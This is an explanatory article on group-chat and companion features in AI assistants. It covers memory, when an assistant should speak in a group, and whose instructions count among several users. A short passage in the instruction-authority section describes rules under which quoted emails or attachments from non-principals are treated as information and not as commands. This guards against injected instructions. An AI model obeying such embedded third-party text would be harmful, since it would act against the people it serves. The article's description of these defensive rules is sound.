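# Group-chat and companion features in AI assistants, and the safety questions they raise

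## What are group-chat and companion features?

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, the best known, is a conversational product that answers questions and carries out tasks using a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies designed these products for one person asking and one system answering, and two kinds of feature depart from that design. Group-chat features put an assistant into a thread where two or more people read and write. Companion features give an assistant a memory, a personality, a voice and sometimes the ability to write first, so that it becomes a lasting presence in someone's life. A companion is an assistant or character that a person uses, or a company designs, for an ongoing social or emotional relationship. Some companies sell apps, such as Replika, mainly for such relationships. Other people form the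 relationship with a general assistant they first opened for something else.

### How an ordinary conversation works

When someone sends a message to an assistant, the software combines the company's standing instructions, whatever the product has stored about this person, the conversation so far and the new message into one long text, called the context. The model reads the context and writes a continuation, which appears on the screen as the reply. The model itself retains nothing of the exchange between replies, so the software supplies the earlier text again each time to keep the conversation coherent.

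Labels inside the context mark who wrote what, and everything from a human usually gets the same label, "user". Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* that training on sample instructions teaches a model to respond to one user. Later training on people's preferences commonly reduces their feedback to one score, which doesn't separately represent people who want different things. The review calls the resulting design premise the single-user assumption, under which the assistant's memory, instructions and permissions all belong to one person. That person is also the assistant's principal, meaning someone whose instructions and interests the assistant ought to act on, though the term is unnecessary when only one person is talking to the assistant.

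Memory, in these products, is information about a person that the software stores and brings into later conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes three steps in the development of ChatGPT's memory. In April 2024, the product began to save short notes, mostly on a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, "dreaming", that draws on past chats and writes up what seems worth keeping, without any request from the user. In 2026, the company rebuilt the system around that process. The new version also updates its notes as time passes, so a note about going to Singapore in July becomes, in August, a note about having been there. Users can read and correct a summary of what the system has gathered, but according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, OpenAI admits that they cannot see the entire profile.

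An assistant's persona, the character it presents, also comes largely from instructions. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) advises people to treat the product "less like a search box and more like a collaborator" and to write custom instructions about themselves and the replies they prefer. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the limit on these instructions rose from 1,500 to 5,000 characters for paying users in July 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT* help index lists separate settings for the warmth, enthusiasm and number of emoji in replies.

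### What more people change, and what more time changes

Suppose three friends are planning a weekend away in a thread with an assistant. One wants the cheapest hotel, another wants a pool, and the third asks, "Can you drive?" A human reader would know at once that the question is for a friend, but an assistant has to infer it. It also has to work out whose budget limits the search, whose card to charge, and whether it should use something it remembers about one of the three, such as a recent redundancy that would explain the interest in cheap hotels. The standard design assumes a single user, so these questions don't come up and it has no ready way to handle them.

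In the research that Chen and colleagues reviewed, assistants misidentified speakers, repeated answers that another participant had already given, and replied to remarks that one human had made to another. Pauses are also harder to interpret in a group. In a two-party conversation, a pause means that it is the assistant's turn, but in a group it may only mean that somebody is thinking. Researchers now specifically test whether assistants can tell the difference.

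Companion features still assume a single user, but they change how long the relationship lasts and who may start the conversation. Memory spares people from introducing themselves again. A stable persona makes it seem that the same character answers every day. Voice features have advanced quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI introduced a model for ChatGPT that can listen and speak at once, which makes interruptions feel more natural. Since September, Plus subscribers have been able to talk with it for up to three hours a day, while those on a $200 monthly plan have no limit. The last companion feature is the proactive contribution, a message that an assistant sends without a request.

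Memory, a consistent personality and unprompted messages each have practical uses. Memory saves a vegetarian from explaining their diet before every recipe, and an unprompted message can alert a traveller to a delayed flight. Together, these features also provide much of what people get from an acquaintance who knows them, sounds the same from week to week and occasionally gets in touch first.

### ChatGPT group chats, from launch to retirement

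OpenAI offered its group-chat feature to the public for just under eight months. The pilot began on 13 November 2025 in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan, for logged-in users on the free plan and three paid plans. A week later, the company cited positive early feedback and said it would open the feature to users of those plans worldwide over the following days.

OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) describes how the feature worked. A user started a group chat by tapping an icon and sharing a link with one to twenty people, any of whom could pass it on. If the user started from an existing conversation, a copy of it became the group chat and the original stayed separate. Everyone could see who was in the chat and leave at any time. Members could remove anyone except the group's creator.

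OpenAI had trained ChatGPT in what it called new social behaviors. The assistant followed the conversation and decided from context when to respond and when to stay quiet, but members could get a reply by writing "ChatGPT" in a message. It could also react with emoji and use members' profile photos in pictures it made. Each group could set its own custom instructions. OpenAI suggested uses such as making packing lists, designing gardens and settling friendly debates as "an impartial referee".

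To protect privacy, OpenAI kept ChatGPT from using anyone's personal memory in a group chat or forming new memories from one. This prevented the most obvious leak, but it also meant that the assistant began every group knowing only what members typed or had copied in. OpenAI said it was exploring finer controls that would let people choose otherwise. If someone under 18 used a group chat, ChatGPT reduced sensitive content for everyone in it, so adults could get a more restricted assistant too. Parents could also turn off group chats altogether.

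The system kept one part of the single-user design by tying each reply to one person. It identified the person it was responding to, chose among the models that person's plan allowed, and counted the reply against that person's usage limit, even if several people had worked out the question together.

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI began retiring group chats in ChatGPT, and from that day nobody could create one, turn a conversation into one or join through a link. Members keep their history. In the United Kingdom they can only read it, and elsewhere they can keep writing for as long as OpenAI leaves messaging enabled. OpenAI still called the feature a pilot, and said in *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* that ending it "keeps the product simpler today" and lets the company apply the lessons to features that can serve more people. The notice contains no usage figures and mentions no safety problem,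 so the closure is poor evidence that group chats were either unpopular or unsafe. The timing fits the stated reason, since on the same day OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for long tasks, released a desktop app that combined several of its products, and announced the end of its Atlas browser.

### What exists in late 2026

OpenAI still supports collaboration, but its newer products arrange it differently. In Pages, a shared document feature from September 2026, several people can edit the same text while each uses their own ChatGPT, and sharing a page gives no one access to another person's private chats or memory. Organisations can also install ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams, two workplace messaging services, where staff call on it by typing its name. OpenAI's *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams* explains that this assistant runs on a service account, an identity of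 its own, and does not inherit the asker's access to files or private channels. An employee can approve the use of a personal app for a particular request without letting colleagues reach the app through the assistant, though everyone in the conversation can read the reply.

A related product, the workspace agent, is a custom assistant that a company's staff build for themselves. The person who builds the agent chooses when it responds. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* (2026), it can answer relevant follow-up messages in a Slack thread after someone first mentions it, or it can respond only when mentioned.

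ChatGPT works differently across private messaging apps. Since August 2026, a plugin for Apple's Messages on recent Macs has let ChatGPT read and search a user's text conversations and prepare or send messages. By default, it asks the user to approve the message and recipients before sending. The other people in the conversation need not have opened ChatGPT. ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp in the European Economic Area in July 2026, and people can message it there as a contact without a ChatGPT account. It is also available on Kakao in South Korea and on Viber.

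Wabi is an AI assistant built around group chats. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded Replika, opened it to the public on 19 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats* (2026). Users set up a chat for an activity, invite others, and have the assistant make a calendar or tracker inside it. Wabi is free for now, and the company has not settled on a business model. Users may connect their email, calendars and bank account. Wabi may pass requests and data from those accounts to AI providers, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The company says its agreements with these providers forbid them to train models on the data.

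The "dot", which OpenAI introduced on 29 September 2026, is probably the general assistant closest to a companion. *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026) describes it as a rival to Muse, an agent that Meta had launched a few weeks earlier. A dot is an agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks, and it keeps working after its owner closes the chat. It has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it is also a colourful, fuzzy character that the owner can name. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a dot notices that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and proposes two deliveries with prices, then waits for approval before it orders. OpenAI's Japanese announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), adds that a dot learns more about its owner's preferences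 and way of thinking the longer they work together, and that people can talk things over with it by voice.

Since 28 October, some American subscribers have been able to text their dots, and the dots text them unprompted with updates that may be relevant. OpenAI markets dots as help with work and restricts them to adults, but they have the features of a companion: a name, a face, a memory, a voice and unprompted messages. Dots differ from the company's two group designs on every point that matters for a shared conversation.

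| | ChatGPT group chats (in retirement) | @ChatGPT in Slack and Teams | A dot, by text message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can call on it | Every member of the group | Staff in enabled channels, but not Slack guests | Its owner only |
| Personal memory | Neither used nor created | Neither used nor created at launch | The same memory as in the ChatGPT app |
| When it writes | When the context seems to call for it, or on mention | On mention | On request, and unprompted |

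Dedicated companion apps, such as Character.AI and the long-established Replika, form a separate market. Tolan, a newer app, had about 250,000 monthly users when it raised $30 million in October 2026, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI reports hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users. If only one in a thousand of them treated ChatGPT as a companion, that group would be at least roughly as large as Tolan's user base. The number of people using companion apps is therefore a poor measure of how many people have an AI companion. Teenagers also use ChatGPT, and OpenAI now has a version called ChatGPT for Teens.

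### Five ways a one-person assistant comes to involve others

The Apple Messages plugin shows that an assistant can affect several people without anyone having set up a group chat. Chen and colleagues conducted a scoping review to map all the ways this happens. A scoping review charts what a field has found without pooling the results into one estimate. They searched five databases for work from January 2022 to September 2026, screened 3,470 records, read 237 papers in full and kept 48. Citation searches and Google Scholar added ten more. From these 58 studies they extracted 118 "risk instances", each a traceable case in which an assistant organised around one person came to involve another, creating an identifiable risk.

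Three of the five pathways involve people directly. The simplest is shared use, where several people use one assistant, as in a group chat, a family's smart-home system or a jointly paid account. In cross-user interaction, the assistant belongs to one person but deals with others on that person's behalf, such as by asking colleagues for information or negotiating a price. The third is shared infrastructure, which can connect people who never meet in a conversation. In one case from the review, two people ran the same application in separate sessions on a cloud server, and both sessions used a temporary data store that did not distinguish between them.

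The remaining pathways involve people who never operate the assistant. Some are involved through information, because a user's mailbox, calendar and documents contain details about other people. Others are involved through sensing, when a microphone or camera picks up whoever is nearby, as an AI note-taker does in a meeting. One product can use several of these pathways. A dot with access to its owner's email takes in information about the owner's friends, and if it then writes to one of them, it is also acting across users.

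The resulting risks include misidentified speakers, leaked information, badly coordinated plans, confusion over who has authority, and damaged relationships among the people involved. Researchers had built or tested a response for only 32 of the 118 instances. The studies proposed responses without building or testing them for another 70, and offered none for the remaining 16.

These counts have limitations. Ninety-four of the instances rest on a study's own empirical evidence, and the other 24 on argument. Thirty of the 58 papers were preprints, and 38 date from 2026, so much of this literature is very new. More important, the reviewers included a paper only if it documented a risk, and dropped 65 at the last stage for not doing so clearly enough. The review is a good guide to how things can go wrong, but it can't show how often they do or whether shared assistants do more good than harm.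 The reviewers make both points themselves.

### Different risks, and where they meet

Group chats and companions raise different safety problems. In a group chat, most problems arise among the people. One person may learn something another meant to keep private, the assistant may obey the wrong person, or it may sway a decision that the group thought it was making for itself. With a companion, the problems arise between one person and the product. That person may come to rely on it in place of other people. The company may profit from the bond, and it may change or withdraw a character the person has grown fond of. Members of a group can also see a bad reply and object to it, which no one else can do in a private conversation.

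Memory links the two sets of risks. It gives people a reason to return to a companion, but it also contains what they would least want others to see. OpenAI's group chats avoided this conflict by excluding personal memory. By contrast, Keverenge describes how a dot's owner can reach the same agent through ChatGPT, Slack or Teams without losing context. In text messages, that context stays between the dot and its owner. If the owner used the dot in a channel that colleagues read, its reply could reveal to them what it had learned in private.

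Information can also move in the opposite direction. Slack says its assistant, Slackbot, builds a memory for each user from that user's Slack conversations and checks for new activity every week. Other people wrote much of the text in those conversations. Users can also import their ChatGPT or Claude memory into Slackbot, which brings a profile built in another setting into a tool they use at work.

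Simpler arrangements produce the same conflict. The cases that Chen and colleagues collected include people who share one account and know that the others can look through its history. Some edited or deleted their prompts, and some moved to their own accounts. When people had privately asked the assistant about their disagreements with one another, the others could later use those questions against them in the same disagreements.

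## When should an assistant speak in a group?

Answering every message works in a one-on-one chat but irritates people in a group, so an assistant in a group must first decide whether to write anything at all. The software has to establish who wrote the last message and whom that person was addressing. It has to judge whether the floor, meaning the right to speak next, is open or someone is about to take it. It also needs something useful to add, and even then the group might prefer to hear it later. A mistake at any of these steps can spoil a good reply. For example, a correct answer interrupts the conversation if the question was meant for someone else.

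### Who spoke, and to whom

Software in a meeting room has to tell speakers apart, whereas in a typed chat the account name identifies the speaker unless people share an account. *BEARING* (2026) compares several methods on recorded group conversations. Picking the seat nearest to the direction of the sound, without a model, identified the speaker 73.9% of the time, while a model using video did so 53.9% of the time. For identifying the addressee, the person a remark is meant for, the transcript alone worked about as well as any richer input, so better microphones and cameras won't solve that problem.

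The wording of a message often doesn't show whom it is addressed to. In *Know Your Role, Take Your Turn* (2026), Jin, Yen and colleagues tested four models on Chinese and English television scripts. Between 71% and 79% of the lines contained no explicit sign of the addressee, such as a name or title. The models struggled most with lines that mentioned one person while addressing another, as in "Has Maria booked yet?" Telling the models how the characters were related usually helped. With that information, GPT-5 mini got the addressees of the Chinese lines exactly right 79% of the time, up from 73%.

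The researchers also asked each model whether each character could plausibly speak next. On the English scripts, GPT-OSS-120B answered yes for 99.7% of the actual next speakers and 99.5% of the other characters. An assistant that relied on such answers to decide when to speak would nearly always treat it as its turn.

High accuracy can also be misleading. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) describes an earlier test on three-person conversations in which GPT-4o identified the addressee 80.9% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 80.6%. When the testers added estimates of where people were looking, accuracy fell to 75.2%.

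People also find it hard to tell who is being addressed in a group. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*, Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026) gave twelve people and several models the same recorded meetings. The people identified the addressee 66.6% of the time, compared with 61.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were not native English speakers, which may have lowered their score. A text-only model was better than the people at predicting who would speak next. The earlier conversation mattered most, and without it Gemini's accuracy at identifying addressees fell to 38.3%.

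### Three policies

The simplest policy is for the assistant to reply only when someone names it, which avoids most of these judgments. ChatGPT in Slack works this way. So do many workplace and Discord bots, which respond to set commands or triggers, as Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *GroupGPT*. The policy is predictable and cheap to run, and people know how to keep the assistant quiet.

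If an assistant speaks only when asked, nobody may think to ask it. *Speak for Me* (Khan, Kirstein and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that stand in for someone absent from a meeting. Assistants guided only by a prompt reacted when someone said the absent person's name, but missed less direct cues, such as the discussion reaching that person's area of work. They stayed silent on 51.4% of the occasions when the person had something to contribute. An assistant can also reply by mistake when someone mentions its name without addressing it, as in "ChatGPT got this wrong yesterday." Jin and colleagues' models handled this pattern worst.

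Another policy is to check at fixed intervals. Shen and colleagues describe an earlier system, MUCA, that calls a language model after every three messages to decide whether to step in. This needs a third as many checks as checking after every message, but the timing doesn't depend on what people are discussing. If someone asks a question just after a check, the assistant won't consider it until two more messages arrive, and by then a friend may have answered.

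The third policy is to decide after every message whether to speak. OpenAI's group chats approximated this by letting ChatGPT decide from context when to stay quiet. This policy offers the best chance of speaking at the right moment, but it costs more to run, and the assistant can misjudge after every message. Typed chat also gives no natural cue for when to speak. *Beyond What to Say* (2026) points out that a message is complete when it appears, so the assistant has no end of turn to detect and has to decide continually.

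### One hotel fact at three moments

Suppose the three friends planning a weekend away are called Ana, Ben and Chloe, and the assistant has found that the Harbour Hotel's pool is closed until spring.

At message 5, Ben says he would love a pool. The fact relates to his remark, but it is too early to mention it. The group is still choosing between two weekends and hasn't picked a town, so nobody can use the fact yet, and discussing it would distract them from the dates. At message 18, Chloe proposes the Harbour Hotel and Ana asks what it costs. The fact is now relevant to a choice they are making, and the assistant could usefully supply it at any point in the next few messages. At message 26, Ana says she has paid a non-refundable deposit. The fact is still true and relevant, but it is too late for it to help.

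A system that checks only for relevance could speak at message 5. To do better, it has to consider whether a more useful moment is likely to come, without having seen message 18.

### The PITCH benchmark

*When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PITCH (Proactive Intervention Timing in Chat), a benchmark, or standard test, of when an assistant should speak in a group. The researchers recruited 89 participants, who held 35 unscripted typed conversations in groups of two to four. Fourteen were about planning trips or events, and 21 were about research topics.

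Afterwards, the participants reread their chats and wrote factual messages that could have helped, using search and AI drafting tools if they wished. This produced 384 candidate messages. For each one, members of the group separately marked an ideal turn and a window of acceptable turns, or said that the message should not appear at all. They then saw one another's choices and could revise their own. This yielded 1,091 judgments from the people who would have received the messages, whereas earlier tests had mostly used invented conversations or asked outsiders.

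Participants often disagreed about exactly when the assistant should speak. Everyone in the group chose the same ideal turn for only 30% of messages, but 77% of messages had at least one turn that everyone found acceptable. Wang and colleagues therefore counted a placement as ideal if it matched any participant's ideal turn.

The researchers tested 15 models in 28 configurations under three conditions. In the live condition, the conversation appeared one turn at a time, and after each turn the model had to decide whether to insert the message now. A yes was final. The second condition was the same, except that the model could also see the next five turns. In the third, the model read the whole transcript and picked one turn. They also gave the live task to people recruited online who had not taken part in the conversations.

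| | Someone's ideal turn | Within someone's window | Within everyone's window* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, whole transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Models, live with five turns of lookahead | 22.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| People, live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
| A random turn | 3.7% | 25.5% | 7.6% |

*Only for messages with at least one turn that every participant accepted.

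Almost all of the models' live errors came from speaking too early. They placed 46.4% of messages before any participant's window had opened and 1.0% after every window had closed. On average, they spoke 27% of the way through a conversation, while the participants' preferred placements averaged 49%.

Part of the fall from 57.8% to 19.0% comes from missing information. The participants chose their ideal turns after the conversation was over, and no live judge can know where a discussion will go. The rule that a yes is final also makes early errors more likely. Suppose a window opens after 20 turns, and a model wrongly answers yes on 5% of the turns before it. The chance that it stays silent through all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so it speaks too early about 64% of the time. It speaks too late only if it answers no at every turn in the window. Five turns of lookahead help little because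 the early placements came, on average, 15 turns before the nearest ideal turn.

Another cause may be that the models rarely consider waiting. Wang and colleagues had another model classify 4,349 reasoning traces, the working that some models write out before they answer. In 92.8% of the cases where a model chose to speak live, it justified this only by saying that the message fitted the current point in the conversation. In another 7.0% it argued that the moment was right, and in 0.14% it explicitly weighed waiting. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they told the model that it held information that could help the group and did not mention any downside to giving it too soon. Wang and colleagues suggest testing other prompts to separate the models' own limitations from the effects of how the task was framed. AI agents show a similar tendency when they talk to each other. In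 *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026), agents prompted to decide when to interrupt tended to do so before they had enough information.

PITCH is strong evidence that models speak too early, but weak evidence that people who are strangers to the conversation would do much better. People matched an ideal turn 23.7% of the time and spoke too early 39.7% of the time, both somewhat better than the models. But the paper gives the number of human placements as 192 in one place and 331 in another. With either figure, the margin of error on the 23.7% is roughly five or six points, about the size of the gap between people and models. The researchers also discarded the work of people who picked the first available turns regardless of the conversation, which was reasonable quality control but removed early placements from the human side only. The best model configuration,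 Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning, scored 32.8%, well above the human average.

### When training makes a model too quiet

Models can also make the opposite mistake. In *When2Speak*, Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) created 216,799 training and test examples from 16,000 artificial conversations. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the conversations, starting from Yahoo Answers questions, and included an AI participant meant to speak one to three times in each. Every example contains up to eight recent messages and a label for whether the AI should speak or stay silent.

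The researchers measure the two kinds of error separately:

- **False-intervention rate** (the paper's term is "False Interruption Rate"): of all the turns that call for silence, the share on which the model speaks.
- **Missed-intervention rate:** of all the turns that call for a message, the share on which the model stays silent.

The assistant should stay silent in about 87% of the turns in the test. The table applies the published rates for one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to 1,000 turns in the same proportion, so the assistant should send a message in 130 of them.

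| Llama-3.1-8B | False-intervention rate | Missed-intervention rate | Wanted messages sent | Unwanted messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on these examples | 73.1% | 12.8% | 113 | 636 |
| After fine-tuning | 4.4% | 52.1% | 62 | 38 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 22.7% | 18.6% | 106 | 197 |

The model talked far too much before fine-tuning, which trains a model further on labelled examples. Fine-tuning mostly fixed this, but the model then missed half the turns on which it should have spoken. In a harder version of the task, where models had to write the message as well as decide whether to send it, four fine-tuned models missed between 74% and 79% of those turns.

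The training data explain much of the reversal. Ordinary training teaches a model to produce the best response to a prompt, which assumes that a response is needed. In When2Speak, silence is the right answer 87% of the time, and fine-tuning penalises unwanted messages and unwanted silences equally. If a model estimates a 30% chance that a message is wanted, silence is the safer guess. The two smallest models learned to stay silent every time, which is right on 87% of turns whatever the conversation contains. The harder version probably adds to the problem because silence is always the same symbol, while a message can begin in many ways, each with a small probability.

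Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good decisions, made the model more likely to speak again. The researchers used a reward with several parts, including an extra penalty for interrupting, and trained on batches in which half the turns called for speech. The batches probably mattered more than the details of the reward. A version that gave plus one for a correct decision and minus one for a wrong one already cut the missed-intervention rate to 20.1%, while the false-intervention rate rose to 21.3%. Roughly two-thirds of the messages this version sent were unwanted, because only about one in eight turns in the test needed a message, compared with half in training.

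When an assistant should speak depends on how harmful an unwanted message would be compared with a missed one. If an unwanted message does harm *F* and a missed one does harm *M*, the assistant should speak when the chance that its message is wanted exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). If the harms are equal, this threshold is 50%. For a warning about a food allergy, a missed message might be nine times as harmful as an unwanted one, which lowers the threshold to 10%. Nama and colleagues recommend adjusting the threshold after training to find a better balance between the two errors.

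The When2Speak results are compatible with those in PITCH. The models in PITCH had no special training in when to speak, and they erred in the same direction as most of the untrained models in When2Speak. However, the When2Speak labels reflect where GPT-4 Turbo put the AI's messages in made-up conversations, so they are weaker evidence of what a real group would want than the judgments in PITCH.

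### Separating the decision from the reply

GroupGPT, a system built by Shen and colleagues, uses different models to decide whether to speak and to write the reply. Whenever a new message arrives, a small model called the intervention judge reads the last 20 messages and chooses one of six actions: stay silent, offer emotional support, make a suggestion, correct a fact, add background, or adjust the tone to avoid conflict. Unless it chooses silence, GPT-4o receives the chosen action, up to 50 recent messages and how often each person has been writing, then writes the reply. Another small model removes personal details from the messages before they reach GPT-4o.

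This division saves money because the large model runs only when the assistant is going to speak. For a busy group with about 1,500 messages a day, Shen and colleagues estimate that it cuts the text the models must process from 2 billion tokens, or word fragments, a year to 0.66 billion. The division also lets developers train the judge for timing without changing how the assistant writes.

The judge appears to improve timing. Shen and colleagues collected 2,500 segments from nearly 50 real group chats and labelled each with the right action. After training on these data, the small judge chose correctly between speaking and staying silent 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.0% for GPT-4o with a prompt and 86.4% for human evaluators. In a separate trial, users rated the full system's timing at 4.38 out of 5, compared with 3.11 for a version without the judge.

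The researchers deliberately made the labels favour speaking, however, to avoid missed interventions, and they describe the large models as too conservative by this standard. The same caution would be an advantage on When2Speak, where silence is the correct choice in 87% of turns. A timing accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how often the correct choice in a test is to speak.

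Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025), in *Time to Talk*, had already tried a similar division in Mafia, a party game in which players look for hidden enemies. They used one model call to decide whether to send a message and another to write it. They prompted the agent to speak more if it had sent less than an equal share of the messages, and to hold back if it had sent more. Over 21 games, it averaged 4.28 messages in each daytime round, close to the human players' 4.54. An equal share makes sense for a player, but an assistant helping three friends book a hotel should probably send far fewer than a quarter of the messages.

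*ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model to decide whether to speak and to write the reply. The model first assesses who is speaking, whether a question is meant for someone else, and whether the group is making progress without help. On turns labelled for silence, GPT-5.4 replied every time when the researchers simply asked it for the next message, and 39.3% of the time with ProACT. These labels are debatable, since the model that graded the results rated only 34.8% of the plain GPT-5.4 replies on those turns as inappropriate.

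### Building in a wait

Khan and colleagues improved their meeting stand-in by having it keep a running record of the topic, open questions, each person's position, what people had already covered and who held the floor. On occasions when the absent person had contributed something, the stand-in's silence rate fell from 51.4% to 2.5%. Because the rate covers only those occasions, it doesn't measure how often the assistant would speak out of turn. The stand-in recovered only about half of the absent person's ideas correctly and in time.

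*Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) makes waiting a rule instead of leaving it to the model's judgment. Jarvis is a voice assistant that joins a meeting after reading a document the participants share. It listens for questions the document answers and claims it contradicts. When it notices one, it adds the problem to a list and stays quiet. It speaks only if it detects the same problem again and nobody has fixed it. It then waits for about two seconds of silence before speaking, and stops if someone else talks for half a second.

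In artificial conversations with planted problems, Jarvis stayed silent in 97% of cases where the speakers resolved the problem themselves. It intervened on 91% of the unanswered questions and 77% of the uncorrected errors. In live meetings with 23 participants, 85% of its interventions came within two turns of the problem, and 163 of 164 contained correct or partly correct information. Jarvis can do this because the shared document gives it a fixed standard for deciding that something is wrong or missing. The friends planning a weekend have no such document, and a useful fact about a hotel may not correct anyone's mistake.

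Oh and colleagues also tried a version that lets people decide when it speaks. It raises a virtual hand and waits for any participant to say "go ahead". If nobody does within a minute, it lowers the hand and discards the message. When asked to choose, participants preferred this to an assistant that spoke up directly.

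## Whose instructions count when people share an assistant?

Ana, Ben and Chloe need somewhere to eat on Saturday. Ana tells the assistant to book the seafood restaurant, then Chloe tells it to book the pizzeria instead. If one person had sent both messages, the assistant could treat the second as a change of mind. With two users, the rule "do what the user asks" doesn't settle which restaurant to book. If the assistant follows the latest message, Ana can write again, and the choice goes to whoever keeps sending messages longest. If it favours Ana because she wrote first or pays for the subscription, it gives her an authority her friends never agreed to.

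The assistant can ask the three to decide among themselves, and often it should. That doesn't help if they have asked it to choose for them, or if it is working on the booking while they are asleep. In those cases it needs a way to combine what different people want, and limits on what any one of them can make it do. A group member's message can also act as an unwanted instruction, changing what the assistant does for everyone else.

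### What the companies' rules cover

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its "chain of command" ranks instructions by authority. Fixed root rules come first, followed by OpenAI's system rules, instructions from the developer who built the application, instructions from users, and finally guidelines that context can override. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority, or the later one if they have the same authority.

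The chain of command puts all end users at the same level. The message format OpenAI describes has a field that shows whether a message came from a developer or a user, but not which user. Read literally, the rule about later instructions would give Chloe the booking because she wrote second. OpenAI probably doesn't intend that, since it also tells the assistant to look for the purpose behind instructions and to ask when the intent is unclear. A developer could settle the matter by giving the group's creator the final say, and the model should then comply because developers outrank users.

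Other provisions matter more once an assistant can spend money. Before a long task, the assistant and the user should agree on what it may do and at what cost, and only the original user or the developer can widen that scope. If Ana allows the assistant to spend £150 on dinner, Ben can't raise the limit. Third parties have even less authority. The assistant may consider their preferences when it interprets a request, and it should avoid disrupting people who aren't users, but quoted text and attachments carry no authority unless someone with authority delegates it. If Ben pastes in an email from the restaurant asking for full payment in advance, the assistant should treat it as information rather than an instruction. One of OpenAI's examples also allows for a second person being present when only one is using the account. If a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, the assistant should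 avoid spoiling the belief, since the user may be a parent with a child listening.

That text dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in December 2025 and August 2026. The company's summaries of those updates mainly cover teenagers, false premises and how a model describes its own abilities, and include no change to how users rank.

Anthropic addresses the case of several users more directly in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Claude takes instructions from its "principals", which are Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Several people may be users at once, and the operator can tell Claude how to prioritise them, for example by giving one user authority over a project's design and another over its resources. Claude should treat instructions from anyone who isn't a principal as information, while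 still being honest and considerate towards that person. The constitution has no procedure for settling disputes between users of equal standing when the operator has given no guidance, as with three friends in an ordinary chat app.

### A formula for several principals

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, state the problem formally. The assistant should choose the action that gives

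max over *a* ∈ *A* of Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *U*ᵢ(*a*; *C*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ), subject to *a* ∈ *F*(*C*ₛ, Π)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *a* is an action, such as a reply, a booking or a decision to reveal something, and *A* is the set of all actions the assistant could take.
- *i* stands for one user, and Σᵢ means adding up over all *N* users.
- *U*ᵢ is the utility of the action for user *i*, a number for how well it serves that person's task, preferences and privacy.
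- *C*ᵢ is user *i*'s private context, meaning their background, preferences and sensitive information.
- *p*ᵢ is user *i*'s role or level of authority.
- *w*ᵢ is the weight on user *i*'s utility. It is zero or more, and someone outside the assistant sets it.
- *C*ₛ is the context that the users share, such as a common calendar.
- Π is the policy, a set of explicit rules about precedence and access.
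- *F* is the set of actions the policy permits.

The formula separates two kinds of priority. Weights allow trade-offs, so a large benefit to one person can outweigh a small loss to another, while the limits in *F* apply however large the benefit. Under a precedence rule, the assistant can't grant a request if that means failing a conflicting request from someone with more authority. Under an access rule, it may reveal private information only to people the policy authorises.

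Suppose the friends rate two restaurants out of ten.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant A (seafood) | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 | 1 |
| Restaurant B (pizza) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |

With equal weights, A wins by 19 to 18. A also wins a majority vote, since Ana and Ben both prefer it. Under a rule that protects the worst-off person, B wins because its lowest rating is higher. That rule isn't a weighted sum, because the person it protects depends on the option. But here a weighted sum also favors B if Chloe's weight is slightly higher than the others'. If Ana and Ben each have a weight of 1 and Chloe has a weight of *w*, A scores 18 + *w* and B scores 12 + 6*w*, so B wins once *w* exceeds 1.2.

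Suppose Ben is allergic to shellfish and doesn't know that A cooks everything in the same oil. His allergy removes A from *F*, so the assistant must choose B, even if all three rated A ten out of ten. Yang and colleagues' limits concern authority and access, but a safety limit works the same way.

Adding the scores also means assuming that a 9 from Ana means as much as a 9 from Ben, and that everyone answers honestly. If Chloe exaggerated and gave B an 8, its total would rise to 20 and she would get her way. An assistant that adds up stated preferences rewards exaggeration, and one that infers preferences from the chat may reward whoever complains most forcefully.

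### Who can set the weights

The weights have to come from outside the formula and the model, and who can legitimately set them depends on the group. Friends have no authority over one another, so equal weights are a reasonable starting point, and only the friends can change them. They might give Chloe more say because it is her birthday or because she lost the last vote. Equal weights and protecting the worst-off are both defensible, but they lead to different restaurants. The company has to choose a default, and it should let the group see and change it.

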